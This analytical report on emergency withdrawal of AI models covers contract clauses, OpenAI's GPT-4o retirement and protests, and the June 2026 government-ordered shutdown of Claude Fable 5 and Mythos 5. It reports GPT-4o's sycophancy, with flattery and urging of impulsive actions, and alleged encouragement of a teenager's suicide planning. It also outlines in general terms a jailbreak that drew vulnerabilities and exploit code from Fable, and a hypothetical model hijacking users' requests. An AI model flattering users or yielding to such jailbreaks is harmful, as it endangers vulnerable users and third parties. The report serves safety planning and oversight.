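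Only an injunction ordering the developer to keep the model running could prevent a withdrawal. Anthropic's terms leave customers free to ask a court for one. A customer might argue that it needs an injunction because the cap on damages would prevent it from being properly compensated. The English Court of Appeal accepted a similar argument in *AB v CD* (2014), a dispute over the termination of a software licence. Few judges would order a company to keep supplying a model that it had shown could help people build biological weapons, but an injunction would be more likely if the developer's evidence of danger were weak.

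Contracts can still discourage a withdrawal, because the claims add up. If a thousand companies like the one in the example each proved $200,000 in extra moving costs, the developer would owe $200 million, even if they could all spend their credits on other models. Large customers may also have negotiated higher caps, guaranteed access or refunds. Those terms are mostly private, so outsiders cannot tell how much these customers could claim.

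Lost business could cost the developer more than damages. If a fifth of those thousand customers left for a competitor, the developer would lose $240 million in revenue a year, compared with a single payment of $200 million in damages. Its lost profit would be smaller than its lost revenue, because it would no longer pay to serve those customers. But customers can leave without having a legal claim or proving anything.

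There is some evidence that customers would leave, but it is thin. Anthropic earned much of its 2025 revenue from two customers, so it has good reason to worry about losing one. The forum user who planned to leave OpenAI over ordinary retirements may not represent business customers, and a stated plan to leave is weaker evidence than a cancelled contract. Anthropic's withdrawal in June 2026 is also limited evidence, since customers may forgive a company that obeyed a government order more readily than one that acted on its own judgement.

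A withdrawal could also increase customers' trust in the developer. A bank that has to explain its choice of suppliers to a regulator may prefer a developer that removes a dangerous model promptly, if the developer also supplies a working replacement. Although an emergency clause protects the developer from lawsuits, customers have more reason to stay if there is a tested fallback model.

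## The retirement and return of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, restored it for paying users within about a week, after they protested, and removed it for good on 13 February 2026. ChatGPT subscribers had no contractual right to keep the model, so the pressure on OpenAI was commercial and social. The case is good evidence of how attached users react to losing a model, but much weaker evidence of how they would react to an emergency withdrawal, because OpenAI explained both removals by pointing to newer models.

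### The first removal and the return

According to Wu's count in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it. OpenAI removed most users' access to GPT-4o the day GPT-5 launched. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI also had GPT-4o write its own eulogy, which Wu lists among the public statements that fed the controversy.

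Within hours, thousands of people were posting petitions and complaints, many under the hashtag #keep4o, according to *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026). One student told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". Others complained that OpenAI had broken their working routines without warning.

OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days as a legacy option, an older model that users could select. Lai's collection of posts ends on 14 August and covers both the removal and the reversal, so the return took about a week at most. Only paying users regained access. Altman then promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever retired the model, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT next month* (2026), but he did not specify how many days.

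OpenAI's terms of use for individuals gave subscribers little basis for objecting to GPT-4o's removal. They let OpenAI change its services, and they promise advance notice and a refund of unused prepaid fees if it discontinues them. A ChatGPT subscription buys access to whatever models OpenAI puts in the product, which weakens any claim that GPT-4o was itself the service a subscriber had paid for. OpenAI's promise of six months' notice covers only its API. EU consumer law goes a little further and can let customers cancel free of charge when a digital service gets noticeably worse, but these users wanted to keep using GPT-4o.

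### The final removal

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. This gave users only fifteen days' notice, about the minimum that OpenAI promises for a preview model in its API. Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using GPT-4o inside their custom GPTs until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, so organisations got up to seven weeks longer than individuals.

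OpenAI gave two reasons for the timing. It had used the feedback from August to make GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 warmer and easier to customise, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which would be 100,000 people for every 100 million daily users.

The percentage probably understates the model's popularity among people who could use it. Only paying users could select GPT-4o, and OpenAI did not say whether it had counted free users in the total. If it had, the share among subscribers was higher. A daily figure also leaves out people who used GPT-4o once or twice a week.

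The second announcement produced a bigger protest than the first. Wu found that posting under #keep4o peaked around the February retirement, though part of the increase may reflect the six months the campaign had had to organise. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT anyway, and four days later it also removed the matching version from its API but kept older versions there.

OpenAI gave in to the smaller protest but not the larger one, probably because it had less to lose by February. Most users had moved to GPT-5.2, and those who hadn't could at least choose a friendlier tone in the newer models. Neither Lai nor Wu measured cancelled subscriptions, so the commercial pressure in either month can only be inferred.

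量子位 reported in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that the campaign was still going in October 2026, eight months after the removal. One supporter was asking OpenAI to publish the model's weights under a suitable licence. He did not want the training data or the methods, and compared this to asking for a finished dish without the recipe. The request is reasonable for an obsolete model, because OpenAI would no longer have to pay to run it, but publishing the weights of a model withdrawn as dangerous would undo the withdrawal.

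### Why the April 2025 rollback was easier

OpenAI had already taken a version of GPT-4o out of service that spring, with far less trouble. The model had become sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the sequence:

1. On Thursday 24 April OpenAI began sending out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and by Friday it had finished.
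2. Over the weekend it watched how people used the new version. By Sunday it had concluded that the model was misbehaving, for example by validating users' doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions.
3. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm quickly.
4. On Monday 28 April it started returning everyone to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

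The episode lasted five days, and the rollback took one day. OpenAI might have avoided it. Some of its expert testers had said before the launch that the model felt slightly off, but the company released the update because the automated test results looked good and users in a small trial liked it. None of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings weakened the signal that had limited flattery.

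A rollback is easier than a removal because users keep a model with the same name and much the same character. OpenAI had been running the restored version a few days earlier, so it knew how the model behaved and had the machines to serve it. Few users had had time to get used to the update, and the company didn't need to find a replacement or persuade anyone to accept one.

That June, OpenAI also rolled back a version of o4-mini less than a week after deploying it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

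A rollback only works when the update caused the problem. If testers discover that a model can guide a novice through making a virus, the previous version may well have the same ability, and the developer would then have to remove both. OpenAI needed 24 hours to complete the rollback in its own app, even with a working predecessor ready, because it wanted to keep the service stable. A developer that plans to withdraw a model within a few hours may therefore need longer, and its plan should include a partial measure, like the Sunday night change, that takes effect while the full withdrawal is under way.

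### Why people wanted GPT-4o back

Lai studied the August protest using 1,482 English-language posts on X from 381 accounts. Two researchers read every post and categorized what it expressed. About 27% described an attachment to the model as a companion or source of comfort, about 13% described depending on it for work, and some described both. More than half fitted none of the categories, as one would expect of short posts under a campaign hashtag.

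The people who used GPT-4o for work had learned its quirks and built routines around its answers. One called it a partner in a creative business. Some who used it for company had given it a name and believed that the character they knew could not exist on another model; one wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui."

Lai also found that posts mentioning a loss of choice used the language of rights almost twice as often as other posts (27.7% against 14.9%). Among posts with the strongest wording, such as "forced" or "imposed", the share was 51.6%, but there were only 31 of these. Grief showed no such pattern. Losing the choice may therefore have angered different people from those who missed a companion, although posts from one moment cannot establish what caused the anger.

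Wu's study covers a longer period and many more people. It examines 61,846 posts in 38 languages, written from 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. A language model, GPT-4o mini, sorted the posts into categories that Wu had defined. Of these, 22,879 posts gave an explicit reason for keeping GPT-4o or for objecting to the changes.

| Reason | Share of posts that gave a reason |
| --- | --- |
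| Trust, emotional support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| The style and quality of its answers | 31% |
| Users' rights, or the unfairness of the decision | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and a shared working history | 11% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a post could count towards two reasons. They are also provisional, because Wu has so far checked only the coding of reasons, against one human reader on 200 posts. Agreement was moderate to good for most categories.

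Both studies suggest that companionship mattered more than work to the people who protested, but this may not be true of everyone who used GPT-4o. Someone who used it for drafting could have switched to another model, or kept using GPT-4o through the API, without posting about it.

Among the protesters' posts that made a specific demand, 46% wanted OpenAI to explain its decisions or take responsibility for them, slightly more than the 42% that wanted access to GPT-4o. Only about 1% asked for compensation or similar redress. A developer that prepared for this kind of protest mainly by limiting its legal liability would therefore address very few of the protesters' demands.

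### The case against the model

Some of the qualities that people loved in GPT-4o may have been bad for them. In October 2025 OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, for which psychiatrists and psychologists judged answers from GPT-4o and an updated GPT-5. It reports that the updated GPT-5 gave 42% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in conversations that suggested emotional reliance on the chatbot, 52% fewer in those about suicide and self-harm, and 39% fewer in those about psychosis, mania and similar conditions.

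OpenAI graded its own products by its own definition of a good answer, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. OpenAI also deliberately chose hard cases. The comparison is decent evidence that GPT-4o handled such conversations worse than its successor did, but it doesn't show how many people GPT-4o harmed.

OpenAI also estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 150,000 in every 100 million, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The estimate covers ChatGPT as a whole at a time when GPT-5 was already the default, so it isn't a count of people attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI warns that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, and that its figures may change significantly as its methods improve.

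In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide allege that GPT-4o encouraged his dependence on it and helped him plan his death. A court has since coordinated a number of mental health cases involving ChatGPT into a single proceeding in California, according to OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work*. These allegations do not establish that the model caused a death, but they gave OpenAI a reason to remove GPT-4o from its main product.

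Many users disagreed. Lai quotes one who credited GPT-4o with saving them from anxiety and depression. About 13% of the posts in Wu's collection that made a demand objected to descriptions of users as addicted or delusional. These users may well be right about their own lives, since a model can comfort most of the people who confide in it and still seriously harm a few.

Users' attachment to a model can also make it harder to withdraw. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can influence them so strongly that they campaign against its retirement. Even without any intent on the model's part, a company that trains a model on users' approval may produce one that users will oppose withdrawing, even if the company later learns that it is unsafe.

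### Would users accept a removal explained by danger?

OpenAI had a safety argument against GPT-4o but made little use of it. In its January announcement, the company mentioned newer models and low usage but not harm to users. But in November 2025, an employee who posts as roon had called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and said he hoped it would die soon. This was probably a poor way to introduce the safety argument to people who thought of the model as a friend. He later deleted the post.

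The closest thing to a test came in September 2025, when OpenAI began moving sensitive and emotional conversations to another model, even when users had selected GPT-4o. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, but many users still objected. In Wu's collection, 5,746 posts opposed changes to the model's behavior, though some of these complaints were unrelated to the switching.

Other companies have met similar resistance. The AI companion app Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 amid concerns about safety and regulation. A study summarised in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) found that its users showed stronger signs of loss than ChatGPT's users did after the switch to GPT-5. But Replika's customers had come to the app for a relationship, so the difference may have had little to do with the reason for the change. Character.AI barred users under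 18 from open-ended chats after a teenager's suicide. *“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) reports that some of them described the ban as "absolute hell".

In these cases the company was mainly protecting users from a product they believed was good for them, and users could reply that they knew better. That reply doesn't work if the model can help a stranger make a biological weapon. Some people who insist on their right to take risks themselves would presumably accept losing a chatbot to protect everyone else. Others would suspect that the company had exaggerated the danger to save money, especially if it couldn't publish the evidence without helping attackers.

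The GPT-4o case cannot show which reaction would be more common, because OpenAI never gave danger as its reason for removing the model. The broader research cannot show this either. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) collected 30 cases in which a company changed or ended an AI companion, half of them for safety or regulatory reasons, but did not test whether the reason affected the response. An experiment could test this by randomly assigning users to hear different reasons for the same removal.

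My best guess is that the protest would be smaller but its core equally determined, because for those users the companion would be gone whatever the explanation. The developer would also have less room to compromise, since restoring a dangerous model would bring back the danger. When OpenAI restored GPT-4o in August 2025, it had to give up only some computing capacity and accept a little embarrassment.

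### How to limit the harm to dependent users

A sudden removal can itself hurt people. Do and colleagues analysed 19 of their 30 cases using 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to detect signs of distress and compared the trends with those in three unrelated forums. In an average case, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by about 10% when the change took effect, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by about 11%. If 10 posts in 1,000 had expressed such thoughts before, about 11 would have afterwards.

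The odds of suicidal language rose about 46% more after changes that removed or severely restricted users' relationship with the chatbot than after changes that left it intact. The odds of language expressing loneliness rose about 49% more where the company offered no practical help than where it did. These estimates come from 19 cases, have wide margins of error, and describe what people wrote rather than their medical condition. They are still worrying enough that a developer should plan for users' distress before it removes a popular chatbot.

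Advance notice seems to reduce users' sense of loss. Do and colleagues cite an experiment in which users who knew that an AI interaction was about to end felt less loss than those whom the researchers cut off suddenly, particularly if they were strongly attached. A company can easily give such a warning in an ordinary retirement, but in an emergency, a week's notice would leave anyone another week to use the dangerous ability, and an announced deadline might encourage people to hurry.

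Most forms of practical help don't require the old model to keep running:

- *Access to past conversations.* The company can let people read and download them after the model has gone. Inflection did this for users of its chatbot Pi. Conversations that contain dangerous instructions would need separate treatment.
- *A replacement with a familiar manner.* OpenAI spent months making its newer models warmer after the protest in August. A developer can't do that overnight, so it should test a fallback model for tone as well as safety while the original is still in service.
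- *A message inside the chat.* Someone who opens a conversation and finds a stranger answering may never have seen the company's announcement. The message should explain what has changed and why, and tell people where to find help if they are in crisis.
- *Partial removal.* If the danger is mainly to vulnerable users, the developer can move their conversations to a safer model first, as OpenAI did in September 2025. This is no use against someone who wants help with a weapon and will not sound distressed.

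The company should also say clearly whether the model is coming back. Poonsiriwong and colleagues read about 800 Reddit posts on the loss of AI companions and found that people who thought the loss was reversible often kept trying to undo it. One described being unable to stop rebuilding a companion that would only "glitch, and die again". People who believed the loss was final were more likely to reflect on it and move on. OpenAI's reversal in August 2025 was kind to users in the short run, but it also showed them that a retirement could be undone. This may help explain why some were still campaigning more than a year later.

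OpenAI has since given longer notice for some retirements from ChatGPT. On 28 May 2026 it announced that it would retire GPT-4.5 after 30 days and o3 after 90. Longer notice in ordinary cases also helps in emergencies. If a company normally gives three months' notice, users have more reason to believe it when it says it must withdraw a dangerous model immediately.

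## The shutdown of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

Anthropic's API stopped serving Claude Fable 5 four hours and 38 minutes after the US government ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals. Officials had first spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. The case is the best public evidence of how fast a developer and its cloud partners can withdraw a model. It is much weaker evidence of how fast a developer would act on its own judgement, because Anthropic thought the model was safe and withdrew it only under a legal order.

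### The timeline

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was on general sale. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity.

On Thursday night, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a *jailbreak*, a way around Fable's safeguards, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

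| Eastern time | Event | Measured from the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early Friday, 12 June | Officials talk to Anthropic for hours and fail to persuade it to pull the model | – |
| 1:00 p.m. | Officials call and give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down | 4 h 21 min before |
| 2:30 p.m. | The 90 minutes run out | 2 h 51 min before |
| 5:21 p.m. | The export-control order arrives | – |
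| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic announces on its status page that it has suspended access | 3 h 29 min after |
| 9:01 p.m. | A user can still reach Fable through Anthropic's app and coding tool | 3 h 40 min after |
| 9:26 p.m. | Amazon posts that Anthropic has asked it to revoke access in all regions | 4 h 5 min after |
| 9:59 p.m. | The same user's API requests start to fail | 4 h 38 min after |

An Anthropic source told Axios about the 1 p.m. call and said officials gave no details of the threat. The 8:50 notice comes from IsDown's *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026), and Amazon's post comes from Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). Both websites copy companies' status pages.

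The user was the programmer Simon Willison, whose *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) includes the log of a script that sent the model a greeting about once a minute until it stopped responding. The log covers one account, so other customers may have lost access somewhat earlier or later, but Axios also puts the cut-off at about 10 p.m.

Amazon's post establishes only that Anthropic had made its request by 9:26. Amazon did not say when it finished removing the models from Bedrock.

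Google and Microsoft do not appear to have published any removal time for their cloud platforms. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) record Fable's launch on 9 June but contain no entry for its removal that month. GitHub (2026), which Microsoft owns, announced on 12 June that it had suspended Fable in every version of its Copilot coding assistant, "effective today". Anthropic later promised to re-enable Fable on both cloud platforms, so both had lost it. Without removal times, outsiders can't tell whether, or for how long, Fable stayed available on either cloud after it had gone from Anthropic's API.

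### What caused the delay

Disagreement about the danger took up most of the time. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) describes a day-long effort by senior officials to get Anthropic to remove the model voluntarily. David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and that Amodei refused (Fortune, 2026).

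The disagreement mattered because there was no binding order yet. Anthropic let the 1 p.m. deadline pass and, as far as is publicly known, had no legal duty to meet it. It would not have needed an order if it had shared the officials' view, and its own view would have made little difference to the timing if the order had come on Thursday night.

Anthropic removed the models within 4 hours and 38 minutes of the order. The removal itself probably took less time, because Anthropic's lawyers had to work out what the order required, and its leaders were still arguing with the administration after learning that the controls were coming. Staff also had to write a public statement, contact the cloud partners and prepare an error message directing customers to another model. Anthropic has not said when its engineers started work.

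Even so, Anthropic withdrew its models much faster than OpenAI had rolled back the sycophantic version of GPT-4o, partly because Anthropic let API requests fail instead of moving everyone to an earlier working model, which is slower but disrupts customers less.

The 90-minute deadline might have been too short even if Anthropic had agreed at once. Anthropic could perhaps have stopped its own API in time, but Amazon and Google would also have had to act on a Friday afternoon.

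Anthropic announced the suspension 69 minutes before Willison's API access ended. He used the time to write a script, but someone else could have used it to get help breaking into a bank. Anthropic considered the model safe and was not trying to stop an attack, so the early notice was a courtesy to customers. A developer with a truly dangerous model should avoid this mistake by cutting off access first and publishing the explanation minutes later.

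### Why everyone lost access

The US government used its export-control powers to bar foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they were, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the government did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everyone because the order took effect immediately and, as the company explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

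Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French engineer working in Texas has an American one. Business accounts are even harder to screen, because Anthropic may know that a software company in Ohio pays for an account but cannot see which employee typed a request, or whether a person typed it at all. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that the restriction could also apply to models inside internal tools and automated agents if foreign staff or contractors use them indirectly.

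Anthropic could in theory have kept a list of American organisations that promised to admit only US citizens. But it would have had to collect those promises, and the customers would have had to check their staff's citizenship, which no large company can do in an evening. A narrower arrangement took two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

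American customers therefore lost a model that the order did not forbid them to use. If one of them had sued, Anthropic would have had a strong defence, because the order left it no time to build a nationality check. That defence would be weaker next time, because Anthropic now knows it may need such a check.

### How dangerous the jailbreak was

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable in a way that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The company called the vulnerabilities minor and already known, and did not mention the demonstration code, which it acknowledged on 30 June.

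Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Anthropic also said that outside testers and its own staff had attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, no developer could release one.

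Officials were more worried about what else the method might unlock. An administration official told Axios that other models were not a comparable threat because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. On this view, a weaker model's ability to find the same flaws mattered little, because someone had got past the safeguards of a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release without them, and the next attempt might go further. A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and said that a fix or a pause would have made the order unnecessary.

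On the narrow technical question, the public evidence supports Anthropic. Its claim about other models is specific enough for outsiders to test. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders ask every day. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's AI testing centre found both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The government has published no technical case. But most of Anthropic's evidence came after the shutdown, so officials did not have it when they had to decide on Friday.

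It is harder to say whether Anthropic should have paused the model while it checked. With hindsight, a pause of a few days would have been much less damaging than the 19 days that Fable was unavailable. But officials had shown Anthropic no written evidence, and a developer that withdraws a model after every alarming phone call gives its competitors an easy way to hurt it. Anthropic also had reason to distrust the callers. The administration had been fighting it since February over the Pentagon contract, and some observers saw the order as further punishment (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Sacks denied any connection.

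A shared scale for judging jailbreaks might have shortened the argument. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on four criteria: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily someone could find it. Amazon's jailbreak would probably score low on the first criterion. For the most severe class, Anthropic proposes to start introducing countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It has not said that those countermeasures would include withdrawing the model.

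### Amazon's three roles

Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors, sold Fable on Bedrock, and gave the government the warning that led to the shutdown. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House himself, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*. An Amazon spokesperson told Axios that governments often ask the company about security risks and that it doesn't share details of those discussions.

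The warning is more credible because it went against Amazon's financial interests as an investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models. But Amazon also had its own models to sell and a cloud business to protect from hackers. The calls from other companies suggest that others shared Amazon's concern, though Axios does not name those companies, and some may have been Anthropic's competitors.

Amazon's inaction may matter more for future emergencies than what it did. It apparently kept Fable available on Bedrock for about a day after warning the White House, and removed it only when Anthropic asked. Amazon seems to have waited for someone else to decide, even though it had evidence of a problem, controlled access to the model on Bedrock, and had customer terms that let it stop offering another company's model without notice. Perhaps its private agreement with Anthropic limits that right, or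 perhaps Amazon saw little point in removing the model from one platform while others still sold it.

Nothing suggests that Amazon resisted once Anthropic asked. Amazon told customers in its notice that it was supporting compliance with the government's order, so it did not need to form its own view of the danger or defend one to them.

### What customers experienced

Willison's request returned a 404 error with an instruction to use Claude Opus 4.8. Amazon and Google do not give service credits for this kind of error.

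Products built on Fable coped in different ways:

- *Notion*, which makes software for notes and documents, announced at 11:04 p.m. that it had disabled Fable. It moved customers' custom agents to Opus 4.8, according to Pingoru's *Notion incident* (2026).
- *GitLab*, which hosts software projects, had no automatic fallback for its chat tool. Everyone who had selected Fable got errors until engineers removed it from the company's services, and then had to choose another model by hand, according to GitLab's *Duo* (2026).
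- *Netlify*, a web-hosting company that passes requests on to AI models, posted a notice only at 4:25 a.m. on Saturday, about six and a half hours after Willison's access ended. By then its customers' requests were already failing, as Pingoru's *Netlify incident* (2026) records.
- *Vercel*, which offers a similar service, suspended Fable for all users and admitted in *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* that it did not know "if or when" the model would return.

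Notion's approach was the best for customers who had left an agent running overnight, because the agent could carry on. The risk was that a task Fable could handle might be too hard for Opus 4.8, and a sleeping customer would not notice the weaker work. For most tasks, weaker work is still better than an error, but a bank would want to make that choice itself.

Anthropic reportedly gave partial refunds to subscribers who had upgraded a Claude plan between 9 and 14 June and cancelled by 20 June. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026) relied on users' accounts and press coverage for this claim, which is not enough to establish the exact terms. Anthropic's standard policy is not to refund payments, so this would have been a sensible exception for people who had upgraded to get Fable. Business customers who paid per request had less to reclaim, because their charges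 stopped when the model became unavailable. Neither Anthropic nor the cloud companies appear to have said what happened to customers who had reserved capacity for Fable.

### The return

The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about any malicious activity it found, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to Stanciuc (2026), *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

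Anthropic restored Fable on its own app, API and coding tools on 1 July, and promised to re-enable it on the three clouds "as quickly as possible". Cloud customers got it back soon afterwards, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The exact times are not public. Notion and GitHub had Fable working again on 1 July.

Customers got back the same model with a stricter filter. Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable sent blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new filter also blocked harmless requests more often, particularly in routine coding and debugging, and some users complained that the model had got worse. *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* (Zheng, 2026) advised Vercel's customers to set up fallback models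 for requests that Fable refused. Because the filter had changed, companies that had tested their software with Fable in June had good reason to test it again in July.

The shutdown doesn't seem to have damaged Anthropic's relations with the cloud companies. Microsoft made Claude generally available on Foundry on 29 June, while Fable was still offline (Virtualization Review, *As Mythos & Fable Flounder from Feds, Claude Flies on Foundry*, 2026). Amazon, which had reported the jailbreak, helped Anthropic review it.

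Google Cloud lists Fable's retirement as "not sooner than June 8, 2027", almost a year after launch. Such a date does not guarantee uninterrupted service, because Google could have kept to it and still left customers without the model for most of June 2026.

### What would differ for a year-old model

Fable 5 was on sale for three days before the shutdown. Anthropic described it as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but few businesses can have come to depend on it in that time. Companies using GitHub Copilot had access only if an administrator had switched it on. Most customers had been using older Claude models until that week, and all of those stayed available. Going back to Opus 4.8, which was about two weeks old, was inconvenient but took little work.

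Unlike Fable, a year-old model would have had time to acquire products built around its behavior, signed orders that name it, government approvals and attached users. The model those customers used before may also have been retired. An older model is easier to withdraw in one respect, because many customers will already have moved to something better, as most of ChatGPT's users had by the time OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o.

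A voluntary withdrawal would avoid the longest delay in the June shutdown, the day Anthropic and the government spent arguing. The developer's own staff could still disagree for days about whether the evidence was good enough. Once they decided, they could choose the hour, write the notices in advance and call the cloud partners before telling the public.

A developer acting alone would find it harder to persuade its partners to withdraw a model. Amazon, Notion and Vercel all cited the government or its order when they cut off their customers, and none of them had to believe that Fable was dangerous, which Anthropic was publicly denying. Without an order, a developer would have to convince each partner with evidence, possibly late at night, and would have nothing to settle any doubts about the contracts.

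Customers would also be less patient if a developer withdrew a model permanently. In June, Anthropic could call the order a misunderstanding and promise to restore the model as soon as possible. Customers who expect a model back within days have little reason to sue or change suppliers.

A developer planning such a withdrawal could reasonably expect to stop its own API at least as fast as Anthropic did, since most of the work after the order did not depend on anyone else. Cloud partners would probably take longer than they did in June unless they had agreed in advance to act on the developer's request alone.

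## Preparing an emergency withdrawal: contract clauses and drills

A developer that wants to withdraw a model within hours needs customer terms that allow it, cloud partners that have agreed to withdraw it too, and staff who have rehearsed the plan. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, describes current responses to AI incidents as fragmented and sometimes improvised. Cloud partners are likely to cause most of the delay, and their contract with the developer largely determines how long they take.

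### The parts of an emergency clause

#### Trigger

The clause should cover danger to outsiders as well as to the service. A developer can define that danger broadly, as "any credible risk of harm", or limit it to severe harm such as deaths or damage to critical infrastructure. The narrower definition is easier to defend. The broad one covers dangers that nobody foresaw, but it would also let a developer remove a model that sometimes gives bad tax advice, which few customers would accept.

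The developer must also choose whether test results alone can trigger a withdrawal or whether an incident must happen first. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, a bill that Congressman Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown only after an incident outside testing, such as unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people. This may be a sensible limit on a government power, but in a contract it would give a developer no right to withdraw a model that testing had shown could help make a virus.

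The contract can't copy an industry threshold either, because RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear ones for when losing control of an AI system should start an emergency response. For biological weapons, O'Brien and colleagues give the example of evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has used similar abilities to design a harmless organism.

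A developer could abuse an emergency withdrawal clause to drop a costly model. Suppose an old model loses $2 million a month and the developer has promised six months' notice. The developer would save $12 million by calling a minor flaw an emergency. Refunding $3 million of unused credits would still leave it $9 million better off, so refunds alone don't prevent abuse. The clause should exclude cost as a reason for withdrawal, let an outsider check the evidence, and make the developer pay for the missing notice if it acted in bad faith.

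#### Decision and evidence

If only the chief executive can order a withdrawal, customers know that someone senior has weighed the consequences, but the chief executive may be unreachable in an emergency. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' hypothetical scenarios, a model starts hijacking other users' requests at 1 a.m. By 5 a.m. the security team has worked out what is happening, and its leader shuts the model down without waking anyone more senior, as the company's plan allows.

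They also describe Toyota's "Andon cord", which lets any production-line worker trigger a pause, and vaccine trials in which either the company or an independent safety board could call a halt. Restarting a trial required an investigation and a review by regulators. AI developers could copy this imbalance by letting a duty officer stop a model for a day while only the chief executive can extend the withdrawal.

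Some failures happen too fast for even a duty officer to stop. In 2012, faulty software lost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in less than an hour. An automatic stop would be quicker, but a badly set one would cut off customers after every false alarm. Automatic stops therefore suit narrow, measurable faults better than judgements about biological weapons.

Whoever decides to withdraw a model should record the evidence and the milder measures they rejected before the shutdown. Otherwise the developer could look for a justification afterwards. Customers usually can't see evidence about a weapon, so an independent reviewer should examine it for them.

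#### Scope and notice

The clause should let the developer withdraw a single model from all customers, under every name and in every version. Continuing to serve a short list of approved customers would protect hospitals but could lead to favouritism. The developer might list its largest customers, or keep the model in its own app while cutting off competitors. Any exceptions should therefore be written down before an emergency and shouldn't include the developer's own products.

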